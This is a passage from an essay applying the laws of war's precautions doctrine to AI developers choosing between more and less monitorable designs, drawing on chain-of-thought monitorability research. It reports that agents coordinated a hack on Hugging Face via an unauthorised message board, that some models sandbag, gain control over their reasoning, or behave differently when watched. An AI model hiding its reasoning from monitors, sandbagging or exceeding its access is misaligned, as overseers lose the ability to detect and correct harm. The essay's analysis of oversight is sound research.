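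Article 57(3) does not specify which comparison to make. Commanders may seldom need to know, since they rarely choose from a long series of targets, each slightly less valuable than the last. A developer could easily create a similar series of designs, for example by changing the number of times a looped model repeats its layers.

Both versions also ignore how much harm is at stake, as the choice between the depot and the bridge showed. Lazar makes the same objection with a block of flats where artillery would kill a few more enemy fighters than snipers would, but also many civilians. Lazar calls Article 57(3) an artificial and implausible way to trade the two values. In the AI example, the rule would allow a developer to ignore a design that scored 96, just outside the tolerance, even if it let nothing through, but would force a switch to one that scored 97 and let through 5.9 acts a year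 instead of 6.

Applying the rule to the choice of weapons under Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires arguing that a precaution is feasible only if it leaves the attack about as effective. A neighbouring part of the law, which forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to enemy fighters, provides a precedent. McMahan quotes a legal writer's test for unnecessary suffering, which is whether other available weapons would have achieved the same goal as effectively with less suffering. But this is the weakest of the three readings because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) does not contain the word "similar".

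### A capability floor

Whoever sets the floor decides which design the developer must use. With a floor of 90, all three designs qualify and the developer must use the smaller model, which lets one harmful act through. With a floor of 95, the developer must use text reasoning, which lets three through. With a floor of 99, only latent reasoning qualifies, and it lets six through.

The legal reading behind this rule treats the attacker's mission as fixed and applies Article 57(2)(a)(ii) to the ways of carrying it out. The American government came close to this reading in a reply to the ICRC about a possible war between Iraq and a coalition of states, cited by Schmitt and Schauss. The government defined feasible precautions as reasonable ones "consistent with mission accomplishment and allowable risk to attacking forces". Under this reading, a commander ordered to destroy the depot would use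 the smallest bomb with a high enough chance of destroying it.

The floor rule cannot lead a developer into a series of small concessions, and it does not require anyone to decide how many points of capability a harmful act is worth. The developer only needs to know which designs meet the floor and which of those does the least harm. However, the rule ignores any capability above the floor. If the floor were 95, the developer would have to choose the text design, which scores 97 and lets 3 harmful acts through, over a design that scored 150 and let 3.1 through.

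A harder problem is how to justify a particular floor. Lazar looks for an answer in the ethics of self-defence. In one example, a woman is about to kill a man. He can shoot her dead, which has a 0.9 chance of saving his life, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, which has a 0.5 chance. If any chance of success is enough, he must try to disarm her, even if the chance were only 0.1. That rule gives almost no weight to his life. A fixed standard such as "reasonable prospects of success" might be a useful rule of thumb, but Lazar wants a reason for setting the floor at one level rather than another.

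Lazar then tries to derive the floor from proportionality. On this view, the man may choose whatever gives him the best chance of survival, so long as it is not disproportionate, and must avoid only harm that adds nothing to that chance. The problem is that he may then kill her for an extra 0.05 even when disarming her has a 0.85 chance of success, because killing a murderous attacker to save a life is still proportionate. A developer using this approach would set the floor at the score of the most capable design acceptable when judged alone. If latent reasoning passed that test, the floor would be 100 and the developer would never have to consider the other two designs.

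A developer that sets its own minimum score can get the same result more directly. It announces that its next model must score 99, finds that only a model with latent reasoning can reach that score, and reports truthfully that no feasible alternative met the requirement. The developer may not be acting in bad faith, because its engineers may have orders to beat a competitor's score of 98, just as the commander has orders to destroy the depot.

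In war, however, somebody also has to justify the orders. Lazar argues that using the least harmful means is not enough if the objective itself is unnecessary, and that the law sensibly covers the choice of objectives as well as weapons, because people fight as a group. Lazar imagines three people, each under attack by someone else. Each of them can survive alone only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. If they belong to a group that can act together, the group does wrong by shooting, even if each member reasonably expected the others to shoot. The wider plan can also help to justify an attack. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that must destroy every bridge over a river to stop an advance. The pilot sent to bomb one bridge might think the harm disproportionate, but the operation as a whole might be proportionate.

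Lazar counts corporations, like armies, among the groups that can act and be responsible as one. An engineering team could therefore satisfy the floor rule while the company failed it by demanding 99 for no good reason. To justify the floor, the company would have to say what the job requires. If an agent that books hospital appointments works well at 92, the company would need a reason other than the job to demand more. The argument applies less clearly to a whole industry. Competing developers have no common way of making decisions, and Lazar thinks that a mere collection of individuals has a weaker duty to coordinate. Each developer could set a high floor because the others had, and it would be hard to say on this account who was at fault.

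### Weighing harm against capability

The weighing rule is closest to what philosophers mean by necessity, which Hurka calls a comparative version of proportionality. Necessity is hard to apply because there is often no alternative to war that would achieve all the same things with less destruction. Diplomacy may recover only part of what an aggressor has taken, or it may fail and give the aggressor time to rearm, making the eventual war bloodier. So the test is whether the additional benefits of fighting justify its additional harms.

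After rejecting the floors, Lazar comes to much the same view. On this view, harm is necessary only if, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra risk it imposes is justified by the extra risk it averts for the people under threat. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second option fails because it adds 5 units of harm to avert only 4 more. The units already include moral weights, so harm to a bystander, for instance, counts for more than the same harm to the attacker.

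McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, supports the same conclusion with two rescue cases. In the first, soldiers can save 100 civilians for certain by a method that will kill one bystander, or have an 80 per cent chance of saving them without harming any bystander. McMahan thinks the bystander's death is not unnecessary, even though a less harmful method exists, because the certain method saves an expected 20 more civilians. In the second, the soldiers can save the 100 for certain but will kill two bystanders, or have a 99 per cent chance of saving them by killing ten of the fighters who are wrongly trying to kill them. Here McMahan prefers the less reliable method, because the certain one would kill two innocent people to save an expected one more. Always choosing the more effective method would therefore give the wrong answer in the second case, as would always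 choosing the less harmful method in the first.

For the three AI designs, the weighing rule depends on how much harm each switch averts per point of capability.

| Switch | Harmful acts averted | Points given up | Acts averted per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning to text reasoning | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Text reasoning to smaller model | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Latent reasoning to smaller model | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

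At a rate of 0.5, every switch averts enough harm to be compulsory, so the developer must use the smaller model. At a rate of 0.8, the developer must give up latent reasoning but may keep text reasoning, because switching from text reasoning to the smaller model averts only 0.67 acts per point. At a rate of 1.2, no switch averts enough harm to be compulsory, so the developer may use any of the three designs.

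The rule gives consistent results across a chain of switches. The figure for switching directly from latent reasoning to the smaller model is the average of the figures for the two steps, so if both steps are worth taking, the direct switch is too. Adding designs to the list can never lead a developer to one that would lose a direct comparison with the starting point.

At a rate of 0.8, the rule allows the smaller model as well as text reasoning. Lazar would accept this, since someone acting in self-defence may choose a gentler and less effective method than necessity requires. Hurka and McMahan take necessity more strictly to require the option with the best overall balance, which at that rate is text reasoning alone. The looser version seems right for a duty owed to outsiders, because they have no reason to complain if a developer is more careful than it has to be.

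Lazar also thinks weighing is the best reading of Article 57(2)(a)(ii). On this view, a precaution is infeasible when what the attacker would lose by taking it justifies the harm it would prevent. The definition of "feasible" that most lawyers use fits this reading well, since it mentions both humanitarian and military considerations. Lazar would rewrite Article 57(3) to match, dropping the word "similar" and telling attackers to choose the lawful target they can attack with "the least feasible danger" to civilians.

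Schmitt and Schauss offer a formula for the same judgement, though they warn against treating it as a mechanical calculation. They multiply each military disadvantage of a precaution by its probability and add up the results, then do the same for the civilian harm at stake. The precaution is infeasible only if the military total is "excessive" relative to the civilian one, by which they mean significantly greater. They say they chose the word to stress the importance of military concerns. But the formula as written favours civilians, because an attacker would have to take a precaution even if the military total were somewhat greater than the civilian one.

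This can change the answer in the AI example. Suppose everyone agreed that one point of capability was worth as much as averting one harmful act. An even exchange would set the rate at 1 and allow all three designs, because no switch averts more than one act per point lost. If a loss of capability counted as excessive only when it was worth at least twice the harm averted, the rate would be 0.5 and the developer would have to use the smaller model.

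### Can capability and harm share a scale?

A rate is meaningful only for a particular test of capability. Suppose the developer replaces its test with a harder one, on which the same three designs score 100, 90 and 80. The designs are as dangerous as before, but the switches now avert only 0.3 and 0.2 acts per point, so a rate of 0.5 allows all three designs. Tolerances and floors have the same weakness. Whoever sets the number must also choose the test, or the developer can loosen the rule by changing the test.

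Even with a fixed test, it is hard to say how much harm a point of capability is worth. Hurka describes the same difficulty in war, where people have to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives and a nation's political independence against both. They can agree on all the facts and still reach different verdicts. Hurka does not consider such judgements hopeless, because some cases are clear, and in the others one can usually identify the principle behind the disagreement. A developer may not need an exact rate. In the example, any rate below about 0.67 requires the smaller model, so two people who favoured rates of 0.2 and 0.6 would choose the same design.

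Hurka argues that most of a war's side benefits should not count in its favor, while nearly all of its harms should count against it. A war does not become proportionate because it would end a recession, and an excessive attack is no more acceptable if it tests a technology with civilian uses. A similar filter for AI might count a model's contribution to medical research but not the developer's extra revenue, which a single capability score could not do. However, Hurka's filter depends on the war having a just cause, which determines the benefits that count, and developers have no agreed equivalent. Most people accept that a company may build things partly to make money, so it would be odd to treat all commercial value as irrelevant. The filter is more useful as a reason to ask for separate scores for different benefits, so that others can see what benefits the developer is getting in return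 for the added risk.

Finally, many philosophers hold that harm one causes counts for more than harm one prevents. McMahan illustrates this with a runaway trolley. Most people think a bystander may divert it to kill one person instead of five, but McMahan suspects that far fewer would agree if diverting it saved only three or four. If each point of capability prevented as much harm elsewhere as one harmful act causes, weighting the two harms equally would again set the rate at 1. Giving the harm caused five times the weight would cut the rate to 0.2, and the developer would have to use the smaller model.

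That figure comes from a case about killing, so it does not apply directly to stolen passwords or damaged software. A developer might also object that a weak monitor only fails to stop harm, which Hurka agrees is usually less serious than causing it. This objection would be stronger if someone else had released the agent. A company that builds and deploys an agent is involved in both what the agent does and what the monitor misses, so some extra weight for outside harm seems justified, even if no one can defend a precise multiple.

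The armed forces do not agree on a rate before a war, and rely on the reasonable-commander test afterwards. Lazar accepts that open-ended weighing invites self-serving answers, but thinks the remedy is better argument about how much each consideration should count, rather than an artificial rule that builds in one view. That is a fair reply from someone working out what morality requires, but it is less reassuring when a company is judging its own product, because once the test results are in, it would not be hard to write a plausible case for 1.2 instead of 0.8.

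A developer could reduce that temptation by publishing its rate, its test and its reasons before it knows how the designs will score. It would be better still for someone with no stake in the product, such as a regulator, to set the rate after hearing from the people who would bear the harm. A regulator will know less than the developer about the uses of the extra capability, and may set the rate badly. But a developer that thinks the regulator's rate is too low can argue publicly for a higher one, while outsiders cannot challenge a rate that a developer keeps private.

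## The oversight designs a developer can choose from and what they cost

To use any of these rules, a developer needs a list of real designs and some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of each. The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* advises companies to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. It gives three examples. A developer might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that has no readable chain of thought, and explain the decision in the system card if it releases the model. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might return to an earlier saved version of the model. If scoring the chain of thought makes a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, the developer might decide that the loss is justified.

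Following this advice requires less of developers than Article 57 requires of attackers. A developer that considered monitorability, chose the less monitorable design and published its reasons would have followed the advice, even if it could have used a safer design with little sacrifice. The advice does have some official backing in Europe. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the EU's code of practice, developers file the requested report on monitorability with the EU's AI Office.

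### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Much of the evidence on what the choices cost comes from OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company summarised in a post, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The researchers built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments between them. In each one, a monitor has to work out something specific about a model's behaviour. There are three kinds:

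- Intervention tests change one thing about a task, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the chain of thought that the change affected what the model did.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
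- Outcome-property tests concern something measurable about the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated to pass its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

Some of the evaluations look for cheating, lying, bias or flattery. Others are neutral and check only whether a monitor can follow ordinary work.

OpenAI scores the results with a metric called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

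g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases the monitor flags among those that have the property, and the true negative rate is the share it doesn't flag among those that lack it. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating runs and clears 80% of the honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it never clears an honest run, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

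Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may behave the same way without the intervention. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time when a hint suggests that answer. The hint explains only 30 of those 50 percentage points, so we should not expect the monitor to find traces of it every time the model gives that answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the total effect as TE = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the rate of the behaviour with the intervention and p₀ the rate without it. The metric for intervention tests uses the ratio TE/p₁, which is 0.6 in this example.

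A chain of thought can score well without being complete. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply that step can still follow the working.

OpenAI found that most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. One test of flattery was an exception, with very low scores. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. These tests don't show whether a higher score means less harm in the real world.

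### Written or latent reasoning

A developer's choice of architecture determines how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write something down. Nearly all leading models are transformers, and in a standard transformer information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through that text.

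The paper distinguishes reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning that it writes down out of habit but could have done silently. A monitor can use both, but the model might stop writing down the second kind, so the first is a firmer basis for monitoring. Latent reasoning weakens that basis by increasing how much a model can do without writing. The paper also mentions hybrid designs, which would keep part of the reasoning visible and the rest latent, as something to investigate.

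UK AISI has followed this question across several developers. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to weaken without effective intervention. They looked at models' behaviour, chain of thought and internal activations, at how systems store memories, and at training models to be honest. They advised developers to track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on, to preserve the means of oversight when designing systems, and to invest in newer techniques as a fallback. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found through pre-release testing that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

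One of the December tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took. When UK AISI made an earlier estimate for Astra's system card, it warned that the figure might be too high because some of the problems may have been in the model's training data. Even half of the 40-minute figure would be more than three times the previous limit.

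Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports OpenAI's position that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. OpenAI researchers attribute the change to a jump in intelligence, not to the loop in Astra's architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that it cannot explain all of it. Based on Astra's general ability, the essay's author would have expected a figure between 5 and 9 minutes, but UK AISI's early estimate was about 30 minutes. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, so at least part of the cause is probably not specific to Astra.

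If the loop did little harm to monitorability, a developer who removed it would lose its benefits and regain little monitorability. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that had no loop, which would also show how much capability the loop added.

### Whether latent reasoning will take over

Experts who agree that Astra is not a fully latent model still disagree about what comes next. *Astra is hard to monitor* collects many of their comments from September 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, feared that developers would naturally keep adding latent reasoning until a model writes down almost nothing. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, thought that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. The essay adds that the current restraint may not last, because if more loops work better, a developer that stays with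 a few will be at a commercial disadvantage.

A commentator who posts as xuan was less worried, because researchers had known about looped transformers for years without anyone using them in a leading model, and because models with many loops are hard to train. Xuan would have changed position if Astra ran the equivalent of about 100 passes before producing a single piece of text. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's does not suggest that many passes.

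Micah Carroll of OpenAI gave a reason why competition might not push developers all the way to the cheaper design. As models become more capable, a fixed amount of bad behaviour becomes more dangerous, so a responsible developer's ability to monitor its models will soon limit what it can build. The essay argues that this would also hold for irresponsible developers, since few customers want an unreliable system that nobody can check. That holds only if the failures are visible and customers suffer the damage. The reason for wanting a duty is that when the damage falls on outsiders, the developer and its customers may both prefer the cheaper design.

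Others disagreed about how much losing written reasoning would matter. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that chains of thought were always too fragile to be a long-term backstop for safety, and it was a mistake to make their legibility a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called chains of thought the best current tool for safety. Nanda was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but saw a serious risk of a slippery slope.

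An OpenAI employee who writes as roon predicted that within a year monitors reading a model's internal numbers would be at least as good as monitors reading its text. Greenblatt doubted this, adding that such monitors might do better within a year only because chains of thought had lost nearly all their value. The evidence so far favors Shavit's position. No existing tool can replace monitoring of written reasoning, and a developer cannot count a tool it hopes to have next year as a safeguard for a model it releases now.

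The decision may also be hard to undo. Alex Mallen, another of the researchers quoted, expects that further development of latent reasoning would lead to agents that communicate with each other in latent form, because it is more efficient. By then, returning to models that reason in ordinary language would be very expensive. If that is right, the first developers to choose latent reasoning have cheaper alternatives than later developers will.

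### A large model reasoning briefly or a smaller one reasoning at length

A developer can also change the balance between the size of a model and the length of its reasoning. For *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI trained a family of models. The largest used about a hundred times as much computing power as the smallest in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it reasons, and measured its capability on three standard sets of science, maths and programming problems.

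They could then compare the monitorability of models with the same capability score. A developer needs this comparison because it shows whether the same job can be done in a way that is easier to monitor. OpenAI found that it often can, if the developer replaces a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort and pays for the extra computing.

OpenAI calls this cost the monitorability tax, and a developer can calculate it in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model reasoning briefly scores 80 and costs $1 a task, while a smaller model reasoning at length also scores 80 but costs $3. The tax is then the extra $2 the developer pays for the same score. But if the large model would score 84 when allowed to reason for $3 a task, the developer could instead count the tax as the 4 points it loses by spending that $3 on the smaller model.

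The tax was small when OpenAI measured it the second way. The company describes it as a slight loss of capability in exchange for far more monitorability. Letting the large model reason for longer is also a kind of precaution, since longer reasoning tends to improve both capability and monitorability. A developer could therefore make a large model easier to monitor without losing capability, as long as it paid for the extra computing.

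The decision rules in the last section compared only capability and harm, so a developer using them would first have to fix a budget per task. Otherwise, the developer could make the safer design look less capable by giving the large model three times the budget.

OpenAI's figures also have limits. The researchers trained each size of model only once, so they cannot separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs. Chance may explain why the medium-sized model was well off the trend. The capability tests closely resembled the tasks used in training, so the trade-off might be different on unfamiliar work. OpenAI did not count waiting time either. A smaller model that writes ten pages before answering may be no use to someone who needs a reply in seconds, even if the computing bill is acceptable.

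The finding is also less useful to a developer at the top of the capability range. If its largest model is already reasoning for as long as is useful, there may be no smaller model that can match its score. OpenAI could measure the tax because it compared capability levels that more than one of its models could reach.

### Model size and pretraining

Developers get much of a model's ability from pretraining a bigger network on more text. A bigger network does more computation for each piece of text it writes, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI therefore expected larger models to be harder to monitor at the same level of capability, though it noted that a small model may use its chain of thought less effectively. The smallest model that can do the job may therefore not be the easiest to monitor.

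OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle makes the problem look harder to avoid. Its two indicators, reasoning without writing and control over the chain of thought, are only proxies for monitorability. OpenAI found that models got better at reasoning without writing as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and almost every developer is trying to lower it. The study's conclusion that models will become harder to monitor as they scale matches what Pachocki told reporters when Astra came out, according to Mills.

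The two OpenAI studies can be reconciled. The 2025 study holds capability fixed and finds that a developer can often get more monitorability, while the 2026 study looks at how monitorability changes as capability grows. Even if a smaller model is the better choice at every level of capability, next year's models could still be harder to monitor than this year's, because developers will be using them at higher levels of capability.

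That makes pretraining different from the loop as a design choice. A developer could leave out a loop and still build a strong model, but keeping a model's perplexity high would mean deliberately building a worse one, possibly a much worse one. A developer could more plausibly choose how large a model to use for each job and save the largest for work that needs it.

A developer might also change the model's pretraining data. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that recent training text may contain many examples of developers monitoring chains of thought, and that this might have contributed to Astra's decline. This is still only a hypothesis. If it is right, filtering out such text would probably reduce capability only slightly, because the text makes up a tiny part of the pretraining data.

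### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason well. In the version most relevant here, a program rewards the model when its final answer is correct. OpenAI suggests that this should help monitoring because the reward depends only on the answer. The model can therefore write whatever reasoning is useful, and training favours reasoning that contributes to the result.

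There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Developers may limit the reasoning's length to save money, which leaves less to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that a model trained on rewards for results, with less and less human-written text to imitate, may drift from legible English.

OpenAI looked for such a decline in monitorability in two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. In those early steps, training seems to make a model both more capable and more monitorable, without a trade-off between the two. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which studies how this kind of training affects monitorability, takes its title from this idea. Two runs from one company are a small sample, though, and OpenAI said the results did not rule out a decline at much larger scales.

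One test in the original paper did seem to show a decline. A monitor's score for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) dropped late in the run. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise. By that stage the model had mostly stopped responding to the intervention meant to make it sandbag, so the monitor was marked down for not labelling ordinary mistakes as sandbagging.

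The researchers corrected this by using 60% of the samples to decide whether the intervention had a real effect on a problem, and the other 40% to calculate the score. Fewer than a tenth of the problems are then usable after about step 600, which is too few for OpenAI to report a result. The correction removes the evidence of a decline on that test, but it does not show that monitorability held up, because there was too little sandbagging left to detect after step 600.

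Research on models' control over their chains of thought was also reassuring at first. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that control increased somewhat with model size, levelling off in larger models, but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. The November study, however, found that reinforcement learning can increase control.

Astra's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length, reports a test that measures how often a model follows an instruction about what its chain of thought may contain. For chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* who was then working at OpenAI, said that Astra's control over its chain of thought had increased during reinforcement learning,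 which had not happened with earlier models.

Pachocki suggested that the training had changed. Models now learn in more complex settings, where their reasoning is mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. The earlier findings may therefore be correct about the training OpenAI used at the time but a poor guide to its current training. A model's control over its chain of thought is only a proxy for monitorability, since a model that can shape its chain of thought may not do so. But the system card also reports a fall on OpenAI's direct tests of monitorability, so the proxy seems to have tracked monitorability in this case.

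A developer has some choice about how far to take this training. It can test the model at intervals, as OpenAI did, and release a checkpoint from before any decline. The released model would then lack whatever the later training added. That loss might be small if the decline came near the end of a run, but in a run like Astra's, where control increased as training went on, an early checkpoint could be a much weaker model.

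### Training on text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. This text is cheap to produce in large amounts, and a strong model's worked solutions can teach a weaker model to solve the same problems. OpenAI's November study found that training on such text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

One possible explanation is that a model which learns from finished examples picks up reasoning partly as a style of writing, which it can then produce without using it to work out an answer. If so, the effect would depend on the examples, and a developer might keep most of the benefit by choosing them carefully, for instance by excluding polished explanations that a model wrote for a reader and keeping rough working.

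This would cost more than using all the data, and going back to human-written solutions would cost much more still, particularly for problems that few people can solve. But it has an advantage over changing the architecture, because a developer can train two small models, with and without the suspect data, and compare them before committing to the full run.

### Scoring the chain of thought

During training, a developer can reward a model for its reasoning as well as its answer, for example by favoring reasoning that is shorter, more valid or free of offensive language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that this can make the written reasoning a less accurate guide to how the model reaches its decisions, because training then favors whatever reasoning scores well.

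Leaving the chain of thought unscored adds no direct expense, and Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong direct pressure on it. But the developer loses some useful tools. Scoring can shorten the reasoning, which makes the model cheaper to run. Marking each step can also help train a model on tasks where the final answer is hard to check, and might make it reason in safer ways. The 2025 paper therefore does not recommend a ban on such scoring, and acknowledges that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought as they are could rule out something better.

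Training can affect a model's reasoning even if the developer never scores that reasoning directly. The parts of a model that write its reasoning may also write its answers, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning too. If the people who rate the answers can see the chain of thought, they may accidentally reward tidy reasoning. Showing chains of thought to the public carries the same risk. Users might spot problems, but the company would be under pressure to make the reasoning presentable. The paper makes no recommendation on whether to publish them.

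According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic accidentally trained some of its models on their chains of thought, which may be why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did. Preventing such accidents takes careful engineering but doesn't require a weaker model, so it is probably the least burdensome precaution a developer can take.

### Getting more evidence from a finished model

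Developers can still take some precautions after training. OpenAI tried asking models a follow-up question, such as whether they had relied on a hint, and letting the monitor read the new chain of thought. This generally improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly at first, and repeating the question improved it further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies.

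A developer can ask follow-up questions only in cases that already look suspicious, so the model keeps its full capability and most tasks need no more resources than before. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

Developers can also spend more on the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, larger monitors and monitors that reasoned for longer generally did better, and the extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the monitored model's chain of thought. A developer that gives up written reasoning therefore gets less from later spending on monitoring.

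The evidence for these choices is uneven, and OpenAI has measured a tax directly for only one of them.

| Choice | Easier to monitor | What the developer gives up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written or latent reasoning | Written, with few or no loops | Some performance and cheaper requests; amount unclear | Clear in principle, but the loop's share of Astra's decline is disputed |
| Size of model and length of reasoning | Smaller model reasoning at length | More computing and time, or slightly less capability for the same computing | Measured at matched capability, with one training run per size |
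| Pretraining | Less capable base model | Potentially a great deal of capability | Better text prediction improves reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Stop before monitorability falls | Whatever later training would have added | Early gains in two large runs; control increased during Astra's training |
| Text written by other models | Less of it, or more careful selection | Cheap training data | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
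| Scoring the chain of thought | Leave it unscored | Shorter reasoning and a way to train on hard-to-check tasks | Good reasons to expect harm from scoring; the safe amount is unknown |
| Follow-up questions | Ask them in suspicious cases | Extra computing in those cases only | Preliminary gains across several OpenAI models |

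## Whether a more monitorable system causes less harm

Article 57 ranks weapons by the civilian harm an attacker should expect from them, and precision matters only as far as it reduces that harm. Monitorability should count in the same way, so a developer that picks the design that is easiest to monitor has taken a useful precaution only if outsiders end up suffering less.

According to UK AISI, monitoring prevents harm in two steps. The monitor detects worrying behaviour, and the detection then triggers an automatic safeguard or human review. A more monitorable system helps mainly with the first step.

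### A formula for outside harm

Suppose a system attempts n harmful acts against outsiders in a year. A monitor catches a share q of them, and the developer stops a share s of the caught acts in time. Each act that gets through does damage d on average. The expected outside harm is then:

h = n × (1 − q × s) × d

The product q × s is the share of acts that the monitor catches and the developer stops. The rest go ahead, either because the monitor missed them or because someone ignored the alarm.

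In the earlier example, each of the three invented designs attempted ten equally serious acts a year and, by assumption, the developer stopped every act the monitor caught. The monitor caught 70% of the acts under the text design and 90% under the smaller model. The benefit of switching from the text design to the smaller model depends heavily on s.

| Caught acts stopped in time | Acts that get through at a 70% catch rate | Acts that get through at a 90% catch rate | Reduction in harm |
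|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Half | 6.5 | 5.5 | 15% |
| One in ten | 9.3 | 9.1 | 2% |

The formula is a simplification. Stopping a days-long attack on its second day is too late to prevent it but still reduces the damage. The four quantities can also affect each other. A reviewer who can read an agent's plan may decide faster how to respond to an alarm, so written reasoning could raise s as well as q. Monitoring may also change n, because 凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

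### Alarms that nobody acts on in time

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how low s can be at a leading developer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents coordinated the hack on an unauthorised message board over several days. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote the report with a contractor from Redwood Research. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, say that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

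OpenAI had several warnings before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June another team followed up an automatic security flag and found activity connected with the board. On 5 July an outage on the board triggered a security incident. Jackson and Ford write that after the breach OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company had let the evaluation continue after the May sighting.

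A more monitorable model might have given OpenAI a clearer warning, but the company might have failed to follow it up, as it had with earlier ones. OpenAI's August technical report lists both more monitoring of chains of thought and a stronger, centralised process for responding to incidents as remedies. It also concludes that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards for these tests to see what the models could do, so part of the failure was a gap in monitoring coverage.

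The weighing rule requires a developer to switch designs if the switch averts enough harm for each point of capability lost. The harm averted is proportional to s, the share of caught acts that the developer stops, so responding slowly has the awkward effect of weakening the requirement to switch. If the developer stops only half of what its monitor catches, the latent design lets 8 acts through instead of 6, and the text design 6.5 instead of 3. Switching from latent to text reasoning then averts 0.5 acts per point of capability lost instead of 1.

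At a rate of 0.8 acts per point, the rule requires a developer that responds to every alarm to give up latent reasoning, but allows one that responds to only half of them to keep it. The less careful developer may therefore use a design that lets 8 acts through each year, while the more careful one may let through no more than 3. A developer that ignored every alarm could truthfully report that monitorability made no difference to safety.

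### Whether the developer must fix its response first

One reply is that answering alarms is itself a precaution. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions, so neglecting one hardly excuses an attacker from taking another. Suppose an air force could practicably have trained its crews to use guided bombs but didn't. It could not defend an unguided attack on a town by arguing that its crews would have missed with guided bombs too. Likewise, a developer should compare designs using the value of s it could feasibly reach, rather than its current value.

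This seems right for choosing a design, partly because of timing. Within weeks, a company can hire reviewers or let a monitor pause an agent automatically, but its choice of architecture may last through several models. It would be odd to base such a lasting decision on the response team being understaffed this month. The company doesn't have to make the repair before choosing a design, provided that the comparison assumes it.

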